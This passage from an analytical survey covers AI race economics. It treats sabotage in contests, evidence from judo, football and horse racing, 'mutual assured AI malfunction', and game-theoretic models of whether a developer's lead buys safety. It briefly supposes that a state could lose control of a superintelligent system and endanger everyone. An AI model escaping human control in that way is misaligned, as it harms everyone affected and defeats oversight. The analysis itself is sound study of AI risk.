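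*Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) calls sabotage a "small number" phenomenon. If a leader with 60 lottery tickets faces one rival with 40, destroying six of the leader's tickets raises the rival's chance of winning by about 2.6 percentage points. If there are instead four rivals with 10 tickets each, the same attack raises each rival's chance by about 0.6 points, and each would prefer that another carried it out.

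In a contest between two, there is no third contestant to target or to benefit from sabotage. Whether the favorite or the underdog suffers more then depends on whether each gains more from work or from sabotage. Suppose each has ten hours to divide between the two. An hour of work earns the favorite 3 points and the underdog 1, while an hour of sabotage by either takes 2 points from the rival. The favorite will spend all ten hours on work and the underdog all ten on sabotage, which cuts the favorite's lead to 10 points, from the 20 it would have if both only worked.

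The size of the lead affects small and large attacks differently. The table shows how much an underdog in a two-player lottery gains from destroying a tenth of the favorite's tickets and from destroying all of them.

| Favorite's chance before the attack | Gain from destroying a tenth | Gain from destroying all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 points | 50 points |
| 80% | 1.7 points | 80 points |
| 95% | 0.5 points | 95 points |

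Minor sabotage is most useful in a close contest, where a small loss can change the result. A wide lead therefore protects the leader from minor sabotage, but it gives the laggard more reason to attempt crippling sabotage, which is most useful against a leader who is far ahead.

### Evidence from sport

Much of the field evidence on sabotage comes from sports in which referees record fouls, because saboteurs usually hide what they do. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter, 2012) studies 1,422 fights at the judo world championships of 2007 and 2009. Referees give a penalty called a *shido* for minor offenses that hinder an opponent's attack, such as bending back a finger to break a grip. A fighter's first *shido* used to give the opponent the lowest score. The sport's federation abolished that score at the start of 2009, so a first *shido* became a warning that gave the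 opponent no score.

Penalties per fighter rose from 0.46 to 0.99, and the share of fighters with none fell from 66% to 42%. Fighters who were penalized received their first penalty after 107 seconds on average, down from 139. The share with two or more rose from 10% to 30%, although penalties after the first had the same consequences as before. Balafoutas and colleagues suggest that fighters committed the one offense without consequences early and then committed more as the fight went on. A general trend probably doesn't explain the rise, since penalties had been falling between 2003 and 2007.

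Fighters committed more offenses against higher-ranked opponents, and lower-ranked fighters committed slightly more overall. The correlation with the opponent's ranking was only 0.15, so ability explains only a small part of the difference. Referees also give a *shido* for excessive defense and for passivity, and a strong opponent may force a weaker fighter into either without the weaker fighter intending to break the rules.

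Football shows a similar pattern. Deutscher, Frick and colleagues (2013), in *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogeneous Contestants*, find that favorites in German professional matches win more tackles fairly and underdogs commit more fouls. In their model, favorites get more from productive effort, and players who put more into productive effort sabotage less, and vice versa. An earlier conference version by Prinz, Gürtler and colleagues, *Sabotage in Tournaments with Heterogenous Contestants*, used 765 top-division matches from 2005 to 2008 and identified the favorites from betting odds. Underdogs may also foul more because they spend more of the match without the ball.

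Matches between unequal teams were less intense overall in that version. Yirka (2012) reports that Gert Stulp's group at the University of Groningen found more fouls between evenly matched teams in German football and American professional basketball. A wide gap between teams may therefore reduce total foul play even as more of it comes from the underdog.

Favorites also break the rules when they fall behind. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments with heterogeneous contestants*, a study of European football, finds that favorites who are losing badly increase their unsporting play more than losing underdogs do. Yellow cards were most common when one goal separated the teams. An established leader overtaken by an unexpected rival may therefore be more dangerous than a laggard that never expected to win.

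Horse racing provides a test of leveling rules because better horses carry extra weight in handicap races. *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action* (Brown and Chowdhury, 2016) argues that these weights can encourage sabotage as well as effort, and a working-paper version tests the prediction on 19,635 British races from 2011 and 2012. A jockey counts as a saboteur if he bumps another horse, blocks its path or rides dangerously. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, the weights made the highest-ranked horse less likely to win, as intended, but also made sabotage more likely. Handicap races may differ from other races in more than the weights, so the comparison is less clean than the one in judo.

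### Holding back to avoid attack

A contestant that expects to become a target may avoid taking the lead. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Gürtler and Münster in which players put in less effort in the early rounds because the leader will attract sabotage later. If being sabotaged also upsets players, they may even help their rivals or damage their own work. In a three-player laboratory version, those leading at the start of the final round suffered more sabotage, and players put in less effort earlier because they expected this.

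These results require the leader to stay within its rivals' reach until the last round. If a player can get so far ahead that sabotaging it no longer makes sense, it has a reason to get there quickly. The players in these experiments also can't hide their scores. A company that can conceal its progress doesn't need to slow down to avoid looking dangerous.

Chowdhury and Gürtler note that holding back can benefit society when effort is wasteful, as in lobbying. The threat of sabotage could similarly slow an AI race that is moving too fast. However, Konrad finds that the possibility of sabotage may also increase spending on lobbying.

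### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply the idea to governments in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if the project seemed likely to give the rival lasting dominance. Knowing this, each state would refrain from seeking such dominance. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

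The proposal concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A rival with such a system could threaten other states' survival, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either risk gives other states a reason to stop the project, even if they don't want to win the race themselves.

The threat of attack could restrain a leader. Suppose two states are competing, the laggard has 100 at stake, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning if the laggard leaves it alone. An attack certain to put the leader out of the race would be worth 80 to the laggard. If the laggard would lose 60 by attacking, including its losses from the leader's retaliation, it will attack. If the leader's chance of winning were only 55%, the attack would be worth 55, and the laggard would not attack. A leader that wanted to avoid attack would therefore keep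 its chance of winning below 60%.

The laggard may also be unable to tell whether the leader's project is a bid for dominance or ordinary commercial research that poses no threat. Attacking harmless research would leave the laggard 60 worse off, so it should attack only if it is more than 75% sure that the project is a bid for dominance. The leader can avoid an attack by keeping the laggard's suspicion below that level. If the leader's work is harmless but it can't show this, it may still be attacked.

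Sabotage is harder to time than nuclear retaliation because it has to come before the project succeeds, while retaliation can follow an attack. Early on, a dangerous project may look much like an ordinary one, and by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Damaging equipment may also only delay the leader if it keeps its research results and can rebuild.

The danger of escalation can also deter sabotage. If the leader would respond with a war in which the laggard would lose 500, the attack would not be worthwhile even at a stake of 200. The leader could reasonably doubt the laggard's threat, but it might misjudge what the laggard would risk. A state that believed its survival was at stake might attack anyway.

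To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear in advance how they would respond to each level of provocation, build large data centers away from cities, and allow more transparency, including inspections. Remote data centers would reduce civilian deaths from an attack but could also make one more tempting. Inspections address detection more directly, since a leader that is holding back could prove it. They would work less well if important advances came from research that needed little computing power.

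The arrangement also has to be mutual, because a leader with much better defenses could stop its rival's project without fearing for its own. With more than two powers, Konrad's bystander problem returns, since a state that would gain from an attack may prefer to let another take the risk.

### Restraint, secrecy or speed

Whether the threat of sabotage restrains a leader depends first on whether slowing down makes an attack less likely. Suppose a project would take ten months at a careful pace or six in a rush, and rushing brings a 10% risk of a disastrous accident. Without sabotage, the careful project is certain to succeed and the rushed one has a 90% chance.

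Now suppose that each month carries a 5% chance of an attack that ends the project, regardless of its speed. The careful project takes longer, so it is exposed to more attacks and succeeds only 60% of the time. The rushed project succeeds 66% of the time, allowing for accidents. The threat of attack therefore makes rushing the better choice for a leader who cares only about success. If rivals could see that the leader was being careful and would then leave the project alone, the careful project's chance of success would return to 100%.

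The example also assumes that a finished project is safe from attack. If rivals could still disable the system after that, rushing would protect the leader less.

Secrecy is attractive when the leader can hide its progress but can't credibly show restraint. It lets the leader continue without provoking an attack, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the leader's precautions. Rivals who can't see how far ahead the leader is may also work at a different pace. If rivals suspect every hidden project of being a bid for dominance, secrecy may provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

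Hardening works differently because rivals may see the defenses and still be unable to overcome them. In the earlier calculation, defenses that halved an attack's chance of success would reduce the attack's value from 80 to 40, below its cost of 60. The leader could then raise its chance of winning to 100% without provoking an attack. But if the laggard also faced an unavoidable loss of 100 if beaten, its stake would double, and attacking a leader with an 80% chance of winning would be worth 80 again.

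Defense also costs money. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a 2005 report that American firms spent between 8% and 24% of their IT budgets on data security. Some of this spending could make AI safer, for instance by preventing the theft of a dangerous model. The rest would draw on the resources that a large lead was supposed to free for safety research.

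## One-shot AI race models and how much safety a lead buys

AI race models in which safety measures slow development can address the last step of the safety argument, that a developer with a lead will take more precautions. In the simplest of these models, each developer chooses between speed and safety only once. The best known of these one-shot models gives an exact rate at which safety increases with the size of the lead.

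### Giving up speed for safety

Armstrong and colleagues published their model as a technical report in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and that team's safety level is the chance that the AI turns out well. If it doesn't, the AI causes a disaster for every team.

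A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, while an enmity of 1 makes a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the difference in payoff between winning safely and having a rival win safely, so a penalty for losing would raise it.

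Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a team would gain by dropping every precaution. If working without precautions would save a developer ten months, a lead of 0.2 would equal two months.

In contest theory terms, a lead in capability is a head start, and cutting precautions is effort. A team's shortcuts can cause a disaster only if that team wins, so a laggard that cuts precautions and loses suffers no penalty for its effort. In an all-pay auction, by contrast, a losing bidder still pays its bid.

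### The lead divided by enmity

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader chooses a safety level of *s*. If the laggard lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. To win, the laggard must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is also roughly its payoff if it does so. Undercutting the leader therefore doesn't pay as long as

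*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*,

which rearranges to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning. Its safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, or 1 if the lead is larger than enmity.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model to races between states. They also find that when the higher score always wins, the laggard chooses (1 − *e*) times the leader's level of safety.

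| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can't choose a safety level above 0.4 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, the laggard's expected payoff would be 0.3 from letting the leader win and nearly 0.4 from overtaking. At 0.4, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.2 either way.

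At an enmity of 1, the leader takes precautions that lower its score by exactly its lead. The laggard takes no precautions, so its score equals its capability, and the leader can slow down only until its own score falls to that level. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader can lower its score by twice its lead, because the laggard also takes some precautions. The laggard does so because it would rather see a careful rival win than win recklessly itself.

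The laggard doesn't give up in any of these cases. Its score stays level with the leader's, and it would win if the leader slowed any further. A lead can therefore allow the leader to be safer even without a discouragement effect. However, this conclusion assumes that the leader will use its lead for safety, since a team in the model has no other use for speed it doesn't need.

A wider lead never increases the risk in this one-shot race, but it can when a race unfolds over time. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, for example, a wider lead raises the risk if enmity is high.

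Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when leads arise by chance. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of *n* teams leads the next best by an average of 1/(*n* + 1). Extra teams narrow this lead, so at an enmity of 1 the average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

### A laggard with less to fear

The formula assumes that the laggard fears a disaster as much as the leader does. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, but a disaster would leave the laggard with a payoff of 0.25 instead of 0. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the laggard a reason to overtake then falls from 0.4 to 0.3. At 0.3, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.325 whether it lets the leader win or cuts its own safety to 0.1 and overtakes.

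A careful leader therefore has to take more risk when its rival is careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind disasters less than democracies do, an assumption they base on research showing that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. Under that assumption, they find that a democracy would choose less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

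Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. In a two-team race with a known lead, allowing it would change little. The trailing team already takes no precautions at an enmity of 1, so it has none left to cut, and the leader can still use its whole lead for safety.

### Races that luck can decide

The formula also assumes that the higher score always wins, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their version, a score advantage of *a* multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(*ma*), where *m* measures how strongly scores determine the winner. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 73% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10.

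Equal rivals take some precautions in such a race, but would take none if the higher score always won. As a state gives up safety, its chance of winning rises at a rate of *m*/4, and winning is worth *es* more to it than an equally safe victory by its rival. But giving up safety also raises the risk of disaster in the half of cases in which the state would have won anyway. The two effects balance when (*m*/4) × *es* = 1/2, so each state's safety, *s*, is 2/(*me*), up to a maximum of 1.

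When one state is ahead, the equations have no such simple solution, but we can solve them numerically. The table shows the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, when both states know how large the lead is.

| Lead | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | Higher score always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 76% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 58% | 50% |

Luck makes an even race much safer, because dropping precautions does less to improve a state's chances of winning. But luck also reduces the safety benefit of a lead. A lead of 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster by 50 percentage points when the higher score always wins, by 22 points when *m* is 10, and by 13 points when *m* is 5.

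With a lead of 0.5, the race is more dangerous when *m* is 10 than when the leader is certain to win. The leader chooses about the same safety level in both cases, 0.49 compared with 0.5. But when *m* is 10, the laggard wins a fifth of the time, and its safety level is only 0.13.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They prove this for states that don't know each other's capabilities. For states that do, they prove only that risk is higher in an extremely decisive race than in one that luck almost entirely decides.

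Their main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was feasible. American spending on the project reached 0.4% of GDP by 1944. The project's calculations had found it improbable that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, and the United States went ahead even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might. The example fits the theory, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, so its stake had risen along with decisiveness.

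### Learning how wide the gap is

Rivals often don't know who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that when each of two teams knows only its own capability and the higher score always wins, each team's safety is its capability divided by 1 + *e*. A more capable team takes more precautions because it is more likely to be ahead.

Suppose enmity is 1 and a team has a capability of 0.9. If it knows nothing about its rival, it chooses a safety level of 0.45, and the chance of disaster is 55%. If both teams then learn that the rival's capability is 0.1, the lead is 0.8 and the leader raises its safety to 0.8, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20%. If they learn instead that the rival's capability is 0.8, the lead is only 0.1 and the leader cuts its safety to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

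A team that is far behind would have to give up so many precautions to overtake the leader that winning would hardly be worth it. When the teams are close, a small cut in safety is enough to change the winner, so each has a reason to take fewer precautions than the other. A team that doesn't know how large the gap is chooses a safety level in between.

How openness affects average risk depends on how often gaps are wide and how much the rivals mind losing. The next table applies the formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere in a given range.

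| Range of capabilities | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When teams know both their own and each other's capabilities, the average risk is lower if enmity is 0.5, because a lead of 0.5 is then enough for complete safety. The risk is higher if enmity is 1 and capabilities vary widely. When teams know only their own capabilities, the danger arises if both are weak, since a strong team takes plenty of precautions. When they know both, a race between two strong teams can be just as dangerous as one between two weak teams.

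The race is safest when teams don't even know their own capabilities. A team that can't tell whether it is strong or weak has an even chance of winning, and cutting precautions would expose it to extra risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that states are ever this ignorant, since most have some idea of how to build the technology they are working on.

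Openness looks better when luck plays a larger part. In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with an enmity of 0.9, knowing both capabilities makes the race more dangerous only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, where luck matters more, close rivals that know each other's capabilities gain little from undercutting each other on safety and quickly become more careful. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's capability has less reason to change its behavior.

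Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of a hidden gap with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the U.S. Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles instead of giving up. They argue that it might not have done so if the Soviet Union had shown convincing evidence of a large lead.

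The end of that story fits the theory poorly. By 1961 the United States had learned that it was the one ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, yet by 1965 it had over 1,000. Learning of its large lead evidently didn't make it stop building, although the number of missiles a country builds is a poor measure of the precautions it takes.

### Disasters that losers can cause

A developer can cause harm without winning, for example by testing a dangerous system during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. In the original model, only the winner's safety counts.

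Suppose instead that the two have equal weight, enmity is 1 and the higher score always wins. A leader with a lead of 0.5 still chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the laggard still takes no precautions. Overall safety is 0.25, so the same lead provides half as much protection as before. The leader can't make up the difference by being more careful, because the laggard would overtake it.

Each state also has less reason to be careful when its rival can cause a disaster too. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, and capabilities range from 0 to 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5 when only the winner can cause a disaster, but 0.25 when both are equally able to cause one. A unit of safety slows each state by the same amount in both cases, but in the second it brings only half the benefit.

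### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed makes a firm more likely to build AGI first, while putting more into safety slows it down but lowers "doom risk", the chance of a catastrophe.

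More firms make the race faster and riskier, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. Beyond a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms still race. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists teach, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

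Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at the same critical number of firms. Extra resources can reduce the risk when there are only a few firms, because each can put more into safety as well as speed, but they increase it when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous.

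None of the results in the paper's abstract or in the account by UChicago Harris involves a firm that starts ahead. They support having fewer competitors, but an industry can have few competitors without having a clear leader. If it consists of two equal firms, for example, it is highly concentrated, but neither firm has a lead it could use for safety.

### When one developer holds back

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes make the whole race safer by committing to caution. If the commitment is credible, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off.

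The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a similar result if the leader commits before the laggard chooses, but the leader loses the race. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader normally wins with a safety level of 0.4. If it commits to complete safety, the laggard wins with a safety level just below 0.8. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%, and the leader's expected payoff is about 0.4 either way.

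A smaller commitment may achieve nothing. If the leader promises a safety level of 0.6, the laggard wins with a level of almost 0.4, and the risk is the same as before. But a leader with a narrower lead has more to gain from full restraint. With a lead of 0.1, its expected payoff would rise from 0.2 to about 0.45, because it would lose to a careful laggard instead of winning recklessly.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, calculates how much rivals would slow down if one of three equal laboratories held back. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, and a year's lead over a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all three stand to gain. In the baseline case, each laboratory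 devotes 50% of its computing power to this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Its rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if all three adopt its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A research share of 0.06% would be best for the three laboratories jointly. Even if one laboratory almost stops its research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. By acting alone, the first laboratory achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that a rule binding all three would bring.

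These numbers describe an invented scenario. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months that the dangerous period takes at full speed are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that laboratories would spend exactly half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would reduce the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

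When one of three laboratories slows down slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. They slow down if the prize is more than three times the value that each laboratory would have without winning it, and speed up if it is less. In the baseline case the prize is exactly three times that value, so a small slowdown by one laboratory has no effect on its rivals.

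The laboratories in the model start even and never observe a lead, so the calculation can't show how long a frontrunner could pause or whether rivals far behind would respond differently. It does show that a laboratory may devote more computing power to safety without slowing down. If a rule forced all three to raise safety's share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, they would also raise research's share from 50% to 75% and leave nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, every gain in safety reduces speed.

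Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly if each published its research findings immediately. None could get ahead, so none would improve its chance of winning the prize by hurrying. This differs from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a large lead makes the race safer. In practice, a laboratory that delayed publication would regain a head start, and some of the incentive to race would return.

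## AI race models that unfold over time

In the one-shot models, each developer chooses its level of safety once, and the leader's level depends on its lead divided by enmity. In a race that unfolds over time, the leader can also wait until it understands the technology better, but a laggard can catch up in the meantime. Models of patent races allow for this too, but they leave out the risk of disaster. When that risk is included, a wide lead makes a race safer under some conditions and more dangerous under others.

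### Deploying now or learning more

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, studies two states that each want to be the first to use a powerful new technology successfully. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge. In every period, a state below the top level has a fixed chance of moving up, whatever its rival does. Research costs nothing in this model, so neither state has a reason to slow it down. Each state decides only how long to wait before using what it knows.

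A state at level 1 can wait or deploy a basic version of the technology. A state at level 2 can also deploy an advanced version, which is more likely to win the race. Full deployment means deploying the most capable version a state can build. A level-2 state that deploys the basic version is deploying only partly, which is safer because it has had longer to understand that version. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without danger.

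States face a similar choice over how to use weapons they already have. President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. This made a quick response more certain, but he knew it also raised the risk that a subordinate would start a nuclear war by mistake.

Each attempt at deployment wins the race, causes a disaster for both states, or achieves nothing, in which case the race continues. If both states deploy at once, the more capable version gets the first chance. Each state loses 1 in a disaster and *e* if its rival wins, where *e* is the enmity between them and is always below 1. When there are several equilibria, the paper uses the one with the lowest risk of disaster, so its results describe the best case.

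### Cautious and desperate laggards

In one of the paper's examples, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1 and enmity is 0.3. Each contestant has a 25% chance of moving up in each period. Full deployment carries a 22% risk of disaster, while partial deployment carries a 5% risk and has a 45% chance of winning.

The laggard waits, because deploying to avoid defeat would carry a 22% chance of losing 1, while defeat would mean losing only 0.3. The leader waits too, since it will probably master the technology before the laggard catches up. If the laggard does catch up, both deploy partly, because each now fears that the other will win first. A lead makes the race safer in this model, where the chance that the race ends in disaster is 4% when one state is ahead and 9% when they are level.

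A laggard with more to lose behaves differently. Suppose progress is slow, with a 1% chance of moving up a level in each period. The basic version gives a level-1 state a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster, and a level-2 state a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. The advanced version adds so much danger for so little advantage that neither state uses it.

If the laggard deploys repeatedly, disaster is almost four times as likely as victory. At an enmity of 0.7, the laggard prefers to wait, and the race has about a 7% chance of ending in disaster whether or not the laggard has caught up. At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard prefers the risk of deploying to near-certain defeat, so it deploys, and the chance of disaster rises to about 41%. If it catches up, the chance falls back to 7% because it can then use the same technology more safely.

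The laggard also has to be capable enough for the gamble to be worthwhile. If its chance of winning in each period were 1% instead of 3%, it would wait even at an enmity of 0.9. The paper's central result is that a gap is safer than a tie when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, and more dangerous when enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable.

A reckless laggard can also make the leader less cautious, since the leader may deploy sooner to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In a race among three states, the safest arrangement is sometimes two leaders and one laggard.

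An outside country that wanted to reduce the risk might therefore help a desperate laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* advises caution about both ideas and suggests reducing enmity may work better, since higher enmity never lowers the risk in the model. The result depends on the laggard being able to win from behind. If it had to catch up before it could win, it would have no reason to gamble earlier.

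### When safer technology raises the risk

Improving the safety of the most powerful version can make a disaster more likely. The table uses the first example again, with an enmity of 0.3 and the leader one level ahead, and varies only the risk from full deployment.

| Risk of disaster from full deployment | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
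|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Waits | Waits | Deploy partly | 4% |
| 18% | Deploys partly | Waits | Deploy fully | 9% |
| 16% | Deploys fully | Deploys fully | Deploy fully | 17% |

When the risk of full deployment falls from 22% to 16%, both states use the technology at once, and the total risk more than quadruples. Even if engineers reduced the risk of full deployment almost to 5%, the race would still have about a 5% chance of ending in disaster, slightly more than when full deployment was so dangerous that nobody tried it.

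In the middle row, the leader stops waiting even though partial deployment is no safer than before. It does so because it now expects both states to deploy fully if the laggard catches up, which makes winning early more attractive.

Once both states are deploying fully anyway, any further safety improvement reduces the risk. States reach that point sooner when enmity is high, so safety research is more likely to help bitter rivals than mild ones. The paper suggests that researchers might sometimes hold back a small improvement until they can offer a large one, or work on making the less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

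### Pacing a rising safety threshold

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down enough for safety research to catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without government intervention.

Each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to a fixed maximum, and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a constant rate, slower than that maximum. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that firm pauses, the risk continues until the threshold catches up with its existing technology.

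Two patterns matter most. In the racing pattern, both firms always move at full speed. In the pacing pattern, the laggard still races, but the leader advances to a point of its choosing above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety catches up first, the leader moves at the same rate as safety while the laggard closes the gap. Once the firms are level at the threshold, both move at the pace of safety and there is no risk.

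Suppose that a year of work at full speed adds 20% to a firm's own profits and takes 10% off its rival's, treating both as continuous rates, and that safety rises at half the firms' top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year, compared with 5% if both pace. Racing therefore adds five percentage points of growth but brings a risk of disaster. For simplicity, assume this risk is the same at any distance above the threshold.

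- If the risk is below 5% a year, only racing survives. Either firm can do better by racing forever than by sharing a safe pace, so an arrangement to pace would break down.
- If the risk is between 5% and 10% a year, both patterns are equilibria. Each firm will pace if it expects the other to, but will race if it expects a race.
- If the risk is above 10% a year, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

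The 10% cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race regardless. Slowing to half speed reduces the growth of the leader's own profits by ten percentage points, while the rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way. At least until the rival catches up, the leader therefore gains from slowing only if the risk it avoids is larger than this loss.

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring this about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that paces until a rival that keeps racing catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. In the lowest range, even the threat of retaliation can't sustain restraint if the firms discount future profits heavily enough.

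When the risk grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to a weighted average of the risks of a race. In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the safe speed as a share of top speed, α is how much a firm's progress affects its own profits, and β is how much it reduces its rival's profits.

### Why a wider lead can weaken restraint

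A leader that holds back lets its rival erase the lead, so the wider the lead, the more it gives up. For example, suppose that the leader is at the safety threshold, that firms discount future profits by 15% a year, and that the lead, *G*, is measured in years of work at full speed. If the leader works at half speed, its rival catches up after 2*G* years.

While the rival is catching up, the leader's profits stay flat, because its own progress and its rival's cancel out. Afterward, they grow by 5% a year. Per unit of current yearly profit, pacing is worth

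6.67 + 3.33 × exp(−0.3*G*).

Pacing is worth 10 to the leader when the firms are level, and its value approaches 6.67 as the lead grows. With a yearly risk of *h*, racing forever is worth 1/(0.05 + *h*) regardless of the lead. At a risk of 8%, racing is worth 7.69, so the leader paces only if its lead is less than about 3.9 years.

| Yearly risk above the threshold | What a leader at the threshold does, if its rival would pace once level |
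|---|---|
| 4% | Races, whatever its lead |
| 6% | Paces if its lead is below about 1.1 years |
| 8% | Paces if its lead is below about 3.9 years |
| 12% | Paces, whatever its lead |

At a risk of 6% or 8%, a larger lead makes the leader less cautious, which reverses the usual safety argument. A leader slightly ahead holds back because it will soon share a safe and growing market, while a leader far ahead keeps racing to protect its advantage. The follower behaves the same way in both cases.

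When risk grows with distance, a leader may also advance some way above the threshold before it pauses. Fudenberg and Koh prove that widening the lead never makes a leader pause where it would otherwise race. A leader with a wider lead therefore pauses at the same distance, pauses further out, or never pauses.

A lead does have one advantage in this model. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm, so a leader at the threshold can prevent it alone by slowing down, for as long as it stays ahead. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the other can still put both at risk. Above the upper cutoff, a leader will slow down even if its rival never does.

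The leader has to hold back early, though. If safety is already far behind, waiting for it to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth and continued danger, so the leader keeps racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety rose at 80% of the firms' top speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, because pacing would cost the firms less growth. Making the technology less dangerous has the opposite effect and, as in the deployment model, can lead to riskier behavior. If the yearly risk fell from 12% to 4%, the firms would switch from pacing without risk to racing, with about a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years.

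In the model, safety research proceeds at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. A leader that pauses gives researchers more time but no more money or computing capacity, so the model doesn't cover whether a leader would spend its freed resources on safety.

### Hidden capabilities

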